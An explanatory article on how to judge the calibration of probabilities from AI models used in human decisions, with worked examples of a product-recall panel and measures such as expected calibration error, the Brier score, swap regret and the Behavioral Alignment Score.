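# Calibration standards for AI probabilities used in human decisions

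## What does a probability from an AI claim, and what is calibration?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, about 80 per cent of the days she gave an 80 per cent chance, and so on. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the idea, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to programs that classify images and text. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them how likely something is and then act on the answer.

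Acting on an AI's answer requires a probability that some factual claim is true and a judgement of how bad each possible mistake would be. The *fact-finder* is the AI model that reports the probability, and the *decider* is the person or body that judges how bad each mistake would be and chooses the action. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. Two clinicians can agree on the chance that a patient has an emergency but disagree about sending him to hospital, because they weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit differently.

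A recommendation given without a probability already includes that weighing, and the user cannot see how it was done. On 576 written cases, the consumer service ChatGPT Health had caught about 48 per cent of true emergencies, while several other models caught between 94 and 100 per cent. Yet all the models that Yamin and colleagues tested, including the small one reportedly behind the service, were good at ranking patients by risk. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to unstated priorities, but they could not rerun the service itself, and it missed more emergencies than its priorities alone would explain.

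They asked for the probability in a separate query that did not mention costs or what anyone would do next, because mentioning payoffs can change the probability a model states. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small models for a probability, then presented the same evidence again with payoffs attached. When the models answered without reasoning first, their stated probabilities moved by roughly 0.16 to 0.24, even after allowing for random variation between samples. Larger models do better on tests of this kind, though not perfectly.

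### The recall panel

Suppose a manufacturer learns that someone was hurt using one of its products. A language model reads the injury report and the engineering records and gives a probability p that a defect in the product caused the injury. A panel then decides whether to recall the product. The model is the fact-finder and the panel is the decider.

The panel judges that an unnecessary recall costs 1 and a missed defect costs 9, in whatever unit it likes. If it recalls, it pays 1 in the event that there was no defect, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × 1. If it leaves the product on sale, it pays 9 in the event that there was one, so the expected cost is p × 9. The two are equal when 1 − p = 9p, which gives p = 0.1. In general:

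action threshold = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

A recall has the lower expected cost when the probability is above the threshold, and leaving the product alone does when it is below. At p = 0.05, a recall has an expected cost of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for doing nothing. At p = 0.3, a recall has an expected cost of 0.70, compared with 2.70 for doing nothing, so the panel should recall the product even though it is probably not at fault. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that reasonably refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

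The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Multiplying both by a thousand leaves it at 0.1, while making them equal raises it to 0.5. One can also work backwards from a threshold to the values behind it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

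A justified recall also costs money, so the 1 has to mean the *extra* cost of recalling a sound product compared with leaving it on sale, and the 9 has to mean the extra cost of leaving a defective product on sale compared with recalling it. Elkan shows that any sensible table of costs for two actions and two states of the world reduces to a single threshold in this way, if the decider measures every entry from the same baseline.

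### What a stated 0.7 claims

The threshold rule needs a probability, and so far nothing guarantees that the fact-finder's number deserves the name. Calibration is the usual condition. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, puts it in terms of the long run: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30 per cent, 30 per cent turn out to occur. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, state the formal version. Let y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let p be the number the fact-finder gives. The fact-finder is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever gives,

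E[y | p = v] = v

The left-hand side is the average of y over the cases that received the number v. Since y is 0 or 1, this average is the fraction of those cases in which the claim is true.

So a stated 0.7 is a claim about a group of cases, and one case can hardly test it. Suppose the fact-finder gives a probability of 0.7 that the defect was to blame, and investigators later establish that it was not. Three in ten of a calibrated fact-finder's 0.7s should end that way. If the defect had been to blame, the outcome would also have been consistent with 0.6 or 0.95. A single outcome can refute only a stated 0 or 1. Ten outcomes do not settle much either. If ten independent claims each have a true probability of 0.7, exactly seven come true only about 27 per cent of the time.

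The average in the definition also runs over a particular population of cases. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call calibration a joint property of the forecasts and the events. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the cases. For example, a fact-finder might be calibrated on all the injury reports that reach a manufacturer. If the manufacturer then starts passing on only the reports that its own engineers found puzzling, the old calibration result no longer describes the cases the model receives, even though the model hasn't changed.

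Two calibrated fact-finders can disagree about every case. Suppose 60 of 100 injury reports trace to a defect. One fact-finder reads only the complaint letters and gives every report a probability of 0.6. Another also reads the laboratory tests and gives 0.3 to fifty reports, of which 15 trace to a defect, and 0.9 to the other fifty, of which 45 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 0.3 on every report. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about rain forecasts of 60 and 30 per cent for a single day, which don't contradict each other because each is an average over a different set of days.

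### Measuring it on twenty cases

Suppose investigators have settled the cause of twenty past injuries, each involving a different product, and the fact-finder had given only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Cases | Defect was the cause | Observed frequency | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.825 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.200 |
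| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.400 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the first column against the fourth, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The three points here are (0.05, 0.20), (0.40, 0.40) and (0.80, 0.60). With perfect calibration, they would all lie on the diagonal. The middle point does, but the left-hand point lies above it (defects were more common than stated) and the right-hand point lies below it. A real fact-finder gives many different values, so the analyst first sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the average stated probability in each bin against the observed frequency. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram alone does not show how many cases each point represents.

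Many machine-learning papers, including the one by Guo and colleagues, instead plot the model's confidence in its *own answer* on the horizontal axis. A probability of 0.05 for "the defect caused it" becomes 0.95 confidence in "it did not", an answer that was right in eight cases out of ten. The point now falls below the diagonal, where readers expect to find overconfidence. The error is the same in both diagrams, so comparing them requires knowing which convention each one follows.

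*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = (10/20) × 0.15 + (5/20) × 0.00 + (5/20) × 0.20 = 0.125

The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 12.5 percentage points. When data are binned, the result depends partly on where the analyst sets the bin boundaries.

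The *Brier score* is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. For a case given 0.05, the squared difference is (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the defect turned out to be the cause and 0.0025 if it did not. The last column of the table adds up to 4.425, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of about 0.221.

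ECE and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently. Defects caused seven of the twenty injuries, so a fact-finder that gave 0.35 every time would have an ECE of exactly 0 on these cases. Its Brier score would be about 0.228, slightly worse than the 0.221 above. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, mention this weakness of ECE, which anyone can push towards zero by always predicting the overall average. The Brier score discourages this because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

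The algebra is short. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports r, she expects a Brier score of

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when r = q. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30. A penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, even though it looks just as reasonable. Under that rule, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.30.

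This was the problem that the meteorologist Glenn Brier set out to solve. Forecasters, wrote Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, were tempted to play the scoring system instead of saying what they thought would happen. His worked example has ten rain forecasts with a score of 0.19, against 0.42 for a forecaster who gave 0.3 every day, the actual frequency of rain. (He added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scores are double the ones computed today.)

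### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration and accuracy are different properties. Suppose a fact-finder answers yes or no to each question and always attaches a probability of 0.7 to its answer. If 70 per cent of its answers are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe, even though nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. A second fact-finder that gives the same answers but attaches 0.95 to each is equally accurate but worse calibrated. Its ECE is 0.25, compared with 0 for the first, and its Brier score is about 0.27, compared with 0.21.

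Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older image classifier with a much deeper one from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A good score on a knowledge test is therefore very weak evidence for the recall panel that events given a probability of 0.05 happen about 5% of the time.

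### Taking a number at face value

A person who receives a probability from an AI can override it or compensate for its known errors. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) discusses, many radiologists replaced an AI's confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew its scores were well calibrated. Most of the models in the triage study gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could compensate by using cases its own clinicians have reviewed to find the cut-off that works best for a given model, even if the seriousness of each kind of error implies a different one.

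Or she can use the number as it stands. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, describes this as treating the predictor as if it were the true distribution, and proves that if the predictor is calibrated, this is the best policy on average for someone who has only the prediction. Without calibration, it can lead to large losses. In the table above, a panel with a threshold of 0.1 would leave all ten of the products rated 0.05 on sale, and the two missed defects would result in a loss of 18. Recalling all ten would have resulted in a loss of 8. The error at 0.80 does not change the panel's decision, because the observed frequency of 0.60 is also above the threshold for a recall.

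Taking a probability *at face value* means that the decider puts the reported number into the threshold rule without correcting it. In that case, the panel recalls the product if the reported number is 0.1 or more.

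## Why does calibration make a number safe to act on, and how much error is tolerable?

If the fact-finder's numbers are calibrated, Simeone's result means that a panel that takes them at face value cannot lower its average loss by responding to them differently. For example, it would not do better on average by recalling all the products rated 0.05.

*Swap regret* measures such second thoughts. Suppose the panel may rewrite its past decisions, but only by a fixed rule that replaces one action with another, such as "wherever we left the product on sale, recall it instead". Its swap regret is the most that any such rule would have saved per case. With a for the action taken, y for the outcome and σ for the replacement rule:

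swap regret = the maximum over σ of the average of [cost(a, y) − cost(σ(a), y)]

Swap regret is never negative, because replacing every action with itself is an allowed swap and leaves the loss unchanged. A fact-finder is perfectly calibrated if and only if every decider who takes its numbers at face value has zero swap regret, whatever that decider's losses are. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, credit this central result to work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in the late 1990s.

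The proof that calibration rules out regret takes a few lines. Consider all the cases that received the number v. The claim is true in a fraction v of them, so taking action a in all of them costs, on average,

v × cost(a, true) + (1 − v) × cost(a, false)

This is the same sum the decider minimised when choosing an action, so no other action would have given that group a lower loss. The same holds for every other group, so no replacement rule can reduce the loss.

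For the converse, suppose the number v went to a group of cases whose true rate is some other number q. One decider who would regret trusting v is enough for the proof. Gopalan and Hu use a decider whose action is itself a number between 0 and 1, and whose loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome. An example is an insurer that sets aside a fraction of each possible claim. If it trusts the number, it sets aside v. The algebra of the Brier score shows that its average loss per case is then (v − q)² higher than if it had set aside q, so its swap regret is above zero. The recall panel would not work in this half of the proof because it has only two actions, and a wrong number can still lead it to the right one.

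### Expected cost and actual cost

Calibration also lets the decider predict its average loss. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two guarantees "no regrets" and "no surprises". The second means that the average loss the decider computes from the numbers, before anyone knows the outcomes, equals the average loss it later incurs. Leaving a defective product on sale causes a loss of 9, so if the panel leaves 100 products rated 0.05 on sale, it expects a total loss of 100 × 0.05 × 9 = 45. If the numbers are calibrated, about five of the products turn out to be defective, and the actual loss is also about 45.

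Decision-makers may see only the loss computed from the predicted probabilities. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim et al., 2021) gives the example of a hospital that cannot follow up on all its patients and so never learns how many of its decisions were right.

An error in the probabilities can break the guarantee that the panel's losses will match its expectations without breaking the guarantee that it will choose the right action. Suppose the fact-finder gives each injury in a group a 0.60 probability of having been caused by a defect, when defects caused 70 per cent of them. The panel recalls all the products, expecting an average loss of 0.40 per case from unnecessary recalls, but the actual loss is 0.30. The panel is surprised by the lower loss but has nothing to regret, because a recall is the right choice at both 0.60 and 0.70.

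### Relying on the number alone

Both guarantees compare the panel only with other ways of using the same number. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the premise that the decider "chooses an action based solely on the predicted probability". A panel member who has handled the product may know a better decision rule, and deciders with their own information need more than overall calibration.

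The costs must also be the same in every case. If a missed defect costs 50 in a child's car seat and 9 in a toaster, the panel needs a different threshold for each. It is then acting on the type of product as well as the number, so calibration over all products together no longer protects it. Like calibration itself, the guarantees do not cover individual decisions, as Zhao and colleagues warn.

### The cost of an error near the threshold and far from it

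No real model is perfectly calibrated, so we need to know how much harm a given error does. Suppose the fact-finder has rated 1,000 injury reports. On 800 of them, its probabilities match the true rates exactly. It gives each of the other 200 a 0.05 probability that a defect caused the injury, but defects caused 15 per cent of those injuries. The ECE is (200/1,000) × 0.10 = 0.02, which seems very good.

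The panel's threshold is 0.1, so it leaves all 200 products on sale. That costs 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 per product, whereas recalling them would have cost 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The mistake adds 0.50 per product, or 100 in total. The panel also expected these products to cost 90 in total, but they cost 270.

There is a simple formula behind the 0.50. If the true rate is q, leaving a product on sale costs 9q and recalling it costs 1 − q. The difference is 10q − 1, or 10 × (q − 0.1). In general:

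extra cost of the wrong action = (cost of false alarm + cost of miss) × distance from the true rate to the threshold

| Stated probability | True rate | What the panel does | Cheaper action | Extra cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | leaves on sale | recall | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.15 | leaves on sale | recall | 0.50 |
| 0.09 | 0.11 | leaves on sale | recall | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | leaves on sale | recall | 5.00 |
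| 0.15 | 0.05 | recalls | leave on sale | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | recalls | recall | 0 |

An error in the stated probability does harm only when the stated number and the true rate lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The amount of harm then depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold, not on the stated number. For example, if the true rate is 0.15 and the threshold is below that, stated values of 0.05 and 0.09 do equal harm as long as both fall below the threshold. Small errors near the threshold often change the decision, but they do little harm because the two actions have nearly the same expected loss there. Errors do much more harm when they put a case with a high true rate below the threshold.

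The ten-point error between 0.60 and 0.70 causes this panel no loss, but it would for some other deciders. A decider who counts a false alarm as 13 and a miss as 7 has a threshold of 0.65, so she would incur a loss from that error but none from the one between 0.05 and 0.15. How much miscalibration is tolerable therefore depends on the decider's threshold and the range of numbers in which the error occurs. Hu and Wu give an example in which the ECE is 0.2, ten times that of the 1,000 reports, but the miscalibration causes no loss. Half the forecasts are 0.4 when the true rate is 0.2, the other half are 0.6 when the true rate is 0.8, and the decider's threshold is 0.5.

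### A ceiling for every decision

The supplier of a model usually doesn't know its users' thresholds. For this situation, Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss*, which is the worst swap regret over all decisions with any number of actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. The limit on the payoffs only fixes the unit, since doubling every cost doubles the regret. Dividing the recall panel's costs by 9 puts them on this scale, so that a missed defect costs 1 and an unnecessary recall costs 1/9. The panel's loss of 100 over 1,000 cases, or 0.10 per case, becomes about 0.011.

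The calibration decision loss is tied to the ECE from both sides:

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

To prove the upper limit, suppose the number for some group of cases is off by g. Since every payoff is between 0 and 1, shifting the probability by g changes the expected payoff of any action by at most g. The decider can therefore overrate the action she chose by at most g and underrate the one she should have chosen by at most g, so she loses at most 2g. Averaging this limit over the groups gives twice the ECE.

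Some models reach the limit. Suppose a model gives every claim a probability of 0.50, and 60 per cent of the claims are true. A decider who earns 1 for each correct guess and nothing for a wrong one would expect the same payoff from answering "true" or "false". If she always answers "false", she is right 40 per cent of the time, but always answering "true" would make her right 60 per cent of the time. She therefore loses 0.20 per case, which is twice the ECE of 0.10.

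More often the loss is well below the limit. Gopalan and Hu consider a model whose numbers are spread evenly over the range and are all too high by the same small amount. If that amount is 0.05, the limit is 0.10, but they calculate that the calibration decision loss is at most about 0.0026. The loss is small because the error changes a decision only when the number is within 0.05 above the decider's threshold, and few cases are. The 1,000 injury reports fall in between, with a limit of 0.04 and a loss of about 0.021 for the worst-placed decider, whose threshold is just above 0.05.

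A decision-maker who knows her own losses can set a tighter limit than the general one. The recall panel's extra loss from a wrong decision is ten times the distance between the true rate and the threshold. When an error puts the reported probability on the wrong side of the threshold, that distance is at most the error itself, so the panel loses at most 10 × ECE per case on average. With an ECE of 0.02, the limit is 0.20. The panel actually loses 0.10, because its threshold is halfway between 0.05 and 0.15.

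Read backwards, the same rule gives a standard. If the panel is willing to lose 0.05 per case through miscalibration, an ECE of 0.005 is good enough, wherever the errors fall. A panel that counted a missed defect as 99 would need 0.0005 for the same assurance. These figures are sufficient and not necessary, and a model that misses them may still be harmless to a given panel. (The calibration decision loss itself is harder to use as a standard, since, as Bairaktari and colleagues explain, nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample in general.)

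### Calibration for a named set of decisions

If errors far from every threshold do no harm, it seems wasteful to insist on accuracy there. Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a weaker requirement. The supplier names a set of cost tables in advance. The model is *decision calibrated* for that set if, for every cost table in it and every decision rule δ that is optimal under some table in it with the same actions,

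average of cost(δ(p), ŷ) = average of cost(δ(p), y)

Here y is the real outcome, and ŷ is a simulated one drawn at random with the stated probability p. Everyone in the named set can use the stated probabilities to accurately calculate the losses from the decision rules in question.

For the recall panel, this is a weak requirement. The average stated probability only has to match the frequency of defects among the products the panel leaves on sale, and again among the products it recalls. Individual probabilities within each group can be wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

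The reduction in the data needed is much larger when there are more than two possible outcomes. A fact-finder that spreads its probability over ten possible causes of an injury, in steps of 10 per cent, could give 92,378 different forecasts, and full calibration requires each of them to match the true frequencies. The data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues show that the data needed grows only polynomially if the named set contains all decisions with a limited number of actions. Their correction led to better decisions than existing methods on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images.

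*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a cautious decider can take a decision-calibrated number at face value. She considers every pattern of true rates consistent with the supplier's promise and chooses the rule with the best average result under the worst of those patterns. If the supplier promises decision calibration for the decider's own costs, that rule is to trust the numbers. If the promise is weaker, she should work out the least favourable true rates it allows and respond to those. With no promise at all, the recall panel would recall everything, because a recall costs at most 1 and not recalling could cost more.

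The price is that decision calibration protects only the deciders whose costs the supplier foresaw. Take the 200 reports rated 0.05 with a true rate of 0.15, and add 400 reports rated 0.09 with a true rate of 0.04. The numbers predict 10 + 36 = 46 defects, and there are 30 + 16 = 46. The panel leaves all 600 products on sale, at a cost of 414. Recalling all of them would have cost 554, so its swap regret is zero. (It would have done better still to recall only the 200, but nothing in the supplier's promise could have told it so.)

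A new chair now counts a missed defect as 15 instead of 9, which lowers the threshold to 1/16, or 0.0625. The panel therefore recalls the 400 products rated 0.09, of which 4 per cent are defective, and leaves on sale the 200 rated 0.05, of which 15 per cent are defective. Both choices are wrong, and across the 600 products they cost 424 more than the right ones. Fully calibrated numbers would have remained safe to act on under the new costs. Zhao and colleagues note that a healthcare provider's costs change in this way, for example when new treatments become available, and they leave each decision-maker to check that their own costs are in the advertised set. A supplier who includes every possible cost table in that set needs full calibration.

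The usual machine-learning test checks a model's confidence in its own answer, and it covers very few kinds of decision-maker. Zhao and colleagues prove that passing the test amounts to decision calibration for people who either accept the answer or say "I don't know", and for whom every wrong answer is equally bad. The recall panel is not in this group. Suppose the fact-finder gives 100 answers of "no defect", of which 86 are right, and 100 answers of "defect", of which 98 are right, all with 92 per cent confidence. It passes the test because 184 of its 200 answers, or 92 per cent, are right. But in the "no defect" cases it put the probability of a defect at 0.08, when a defect had caused 14 per cent of the injuries. The panel therefore leaves those products on sale and loses 0.40 on each.

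### What acting on a language model's confidence would earn

The choice between accepting an answer and setting it aside is still a common one for people who use language models, and it has its own score. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, define the *Behavioral Alignment Score* (BAS) as follows. A user with threshold t accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence s is at least t. A correct answer earns her 1, a wrong one costs her t/(1 − t), and setting the answer aside earns nothing. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine times as much. BAS is the average result over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the sum has a simple form:

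- if the answer is right, the score is s
- if the answer is wrong, the score is s + ln(1 − s)

An answer given with confidence 0.9 therefore scores 0.9 if it is right and about −1.40 if it is wrong. At 0.99, a wrong answer scores about −3.62. A model that is right with probability p and states confidence s has an expected score of s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. BAS, like the Brier score, thus rewards a model for stating its actual probability of being right. In BAS, unlike in the Brier score, zero is the score for discarding every answer, so a model that scores below zero is worse for its users, over all thresholds combined, than no answers at all.

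Wu and colleagues asked twelve models to answer questions from three tests and give their confidence in each answer. All twelve scored above zero on multiple-choice medical questions (0.39 to 0.76) and below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (−0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 down to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini). On competition mathematics, scores ranged from 0.57 to −6.52. Larger and more accurate models tended to do better, but there were exceptions. GPT-4o solved 11.7 per cent of the mathematics problems, compared with 5 per cent for the smallest Mistral model, but scored lower (−5.06 against −1.68) because it gave much higher confidence to its wrong answers.

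ECE did not reflect some of these differences. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had ECEs of 68.1 and 68.8 per cent, but BAS values of −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers came with a confidence close to 1, which even the strictest users would accept. When Wu and colleagues corrected Llama's numbers using questions with known answers, its BAS rose to 0.02. Acting on the raw numbers had therefore lowered the score by about 3 per question. That loss is more than twice the ECE, which is possible because BAS puts no upper limit on the penalty for a wrong answer.

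Most of those models date from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, records of tasks carried out by AI agents and asked how likely it was that each agent had succeeded. Its BAS was −0.04 on software repairs, −2.48 on office workflows and −2.17 on a set of long tasks requiring specialised skills. Qwen-3.8 27B, a much smaller model, scored higher on all three, but was also below zero on the last two.

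King and colleagues also plotted the results threshold by threshold. For users with low thresholds, the method of getting a confidence hardly mattered, because accepting everything was the best policy, but losses appeared as the threshold rose. With one method of getting a confidence from Qwen, the strictest users lost as much as 3.6 per task on the office workflows. A single average over thresholds hides this, so someone who knows her own threshold should look at the result there. Wu and colleagues account for these differences by letting the user weight some thresholds more than others.

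When a model's confidence is badly calibrated, a user can still look for a cut-off that happens to work, as Yamin and colleagues suggest for hospitals. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to pick the court ruling that fits a legal passage. In some items, none of the rulings offered was correct. The model picked one anyway in 60 per cent of those items, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Ignoring every answer with a stated confidence below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but finding that cut-off required items whose correct answers were already known.

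## Why can a calibrated number still be of no use?

Suppose defects cause 30 per cent of the injuries that reach the recall panel, and the fact-finder gives every report a probability of 0.3. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, like the constant 0.35 on the twenty past injuries. But the panel could have written 0.3 on every file without opening any of them, so the number doesn't help it tell which injuries were caused by defects.

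*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) calls calibration a weak condition for this reason, and notes that infinitely many predictors can satisfy it. A training method that rewarded only calibration could produce a model that always predicts the base rate.

### Splitting the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, one of which measures what the constant forecast lacks:

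Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let b be the base rate, and let q be the observed frequency among the cases that received the number p. Averaging over all cases,

- reliability = average of (p − q)²
- resolution = average of (q − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability, despite its name, measures error. It is 0 for a calibrated fact-finder and grows as the fact-finder's numbers get further from the frequencies. Resolution measures how well the numbers sort the cases into groups with different frequencies, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the cases.

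The proof uses only the algebra of the Brier score from earlier. Within a group, the average squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability. The average of q is b, and the variance of q is the resolution, so the average of q² is b² + resolution. The second term therefore averages b − b² − resolution, which equals uncertainty − resolution.

For the fact-finder that always gives 0.3, reliability and resolution are both 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another calibrated fact-finder gives 0.1 to half the reports and 0.5 to the other half. Each group's frequency is 0.2 away from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and the Brier score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

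Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the first two terms are also differences between scores. Reliability is how much the score improves when every stated number is replaced with the frequency observed for it, and resolution is how much those corrected numbers beat the base rate. In the table of twenty past injuries, reliability was about 0.021, resolution 0.028 and uncertainty 0.228, which gives the score of 0.221. The fact-finder beat a constant 0.35 only narrowly because its miscalibration cancelled most of its resolution.

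Low resolution can have different causes. Gopalan and Hu observe that a large squared loss may mean the outcomes are close to random, or that they follow a pattern too complex for the model to find. The panel can't tell from the score whether a better fact-finder is possible.

### When a better score changes a decision

Suppose a decider loses 2 on a false alarm and 3 on a miss, so her threshold for acting is 2/5 = 0.4. If every report gets 0.3, she never acts and loses an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 per case. With the second fact-finder, she leaves the 0.1 group alone, losing an average of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 per case, and acts on the 0.5 group, losing an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1.00 per case. Her average loss across both groups falls to 0.65.

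The recall panel, with losses of 1 and 9 and a threshold of 0.1, gains nothing from more detailed numbers. It recalls everything whether the numbers are all 0.3 or are split between 0.1 and 0.5, and it loses 0.70 per case either way. (At exactly 0.1 the two actions have the same expected loss, so leaving that group on sale wouldn't help.) The split numbers do separate higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones, but neither number is below the threshold, so the panel has no reason to change its decision.

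A third calibrated fact-finder picks out a fifth of the reports as almost certainly harmless, giving them 0.02, and gives the rest 0.37.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score | Loss with costs 2 and 3 | Loss for the recall panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for all | 0.210 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 for half, 0.5 for half | 0.170 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 for a fifth, 0.37 for the rest | 0.190 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

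The third fact-finder has a worse Brier score than the second, but the panel should prefer it because it lets the panel leave a fifth of the products on sale. It doesn't help the other decider, because both of its probabilities, 0.02 and 0.37, are below that decider's threshold of 0.4 and so lead to the same decision.

The Brier score can mislead a particular decider in this way because it is an average over deciders. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend plotting a *Murphy curve*, which shows the average loss at every threshold t when the loss is 2t for a false alarm and 2(1 − t) for a miss. The area under the curve is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, every decider is better off with that forecaster. In their data on solar flares, the American weather agency's curve was lower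 than the Korean agency's at every threshold. When the curves cross, as they do for the second and third fact-finders here, the choice depends on the decider's threshold.

### Sharpness comes second

*Sharpness* is how far the stated probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 and 1. For a calibrated fact-finder, it is the same as resolution, because the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, judged forecasters by the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

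Their main example is wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. Two methods each gave a range meant to contain the wind speed two hours later 90 per cent of the time, and both came close (89.2 and 88.4 per cent). The ranges averaged 7.5 metres per second wide for the method that relied on the latest reading and its own recent errors, but only 5.3 for the one that also used readings from nearby weather towers. A check of calibration alone would hardly have distinguished the two methods, but an operator planning the next two hours would much prefer the second.

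Calibration has to come before sharpness because sharpness, as Gneiting and colleagues define it, is a property of the forecasts alone, so a forecaster can increase it by exaggerating. Suppose the second fact-finder rounds its 0.1s down to 0 and its 0.5s up to 1. Its forecasts are now as sharp as possible and its resolution is still 0.04, but its reliability term has risen from 0 to 0.13. Its Brier score is 0.30, much worse than the 0.21 for a constant forecast of 0.3. A panel that counted a missed defect as a loss of 19 and a needless recall as a loss of 1 would recall any product with a defect probability above 0.05. With the original forecasts, it would recall everything and lose 0.70 per case. With the exaggerated ones, it would leave half the products on sale and lose 1.20 per case.

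Competitions can encourage exaggeration even when they use a proper scoring rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who is forecasting American politics in 2025 and thinks either candidate is equally likely to win the presidential election. She could pick a winner and answer every other question as if that candidate had won. If the answers depended entirely on the election, giving 0.5 throughout would earn a Brier score of 0.25 whoever won, while the gamble would earn either a perfect 0 or a 1. The gamble's expected score is twice as bad, but it has an even chance of coming first. A panel that picks its fact-finder from the top of a leaderboard may therefore pick one that gambled and got lucky.

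### Ranking true claims above false ones

Papers on language models often report another measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A fact-finder that gives every claim the same number has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every true claim above every false one has an AUROC of 1.

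Out of 100 reports, the second fact-finder rates 50 at 0.1, of which 5 trace to a defect, and the other 50 at 0.5, of which 25 do. Pairing each of the 30 true claims with each of the 70 false ones gives 2,100 pairs. The true claim has the higher number in 25 × 45 = 1,125 pairs, and the two tie in 850. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or about 0.74.

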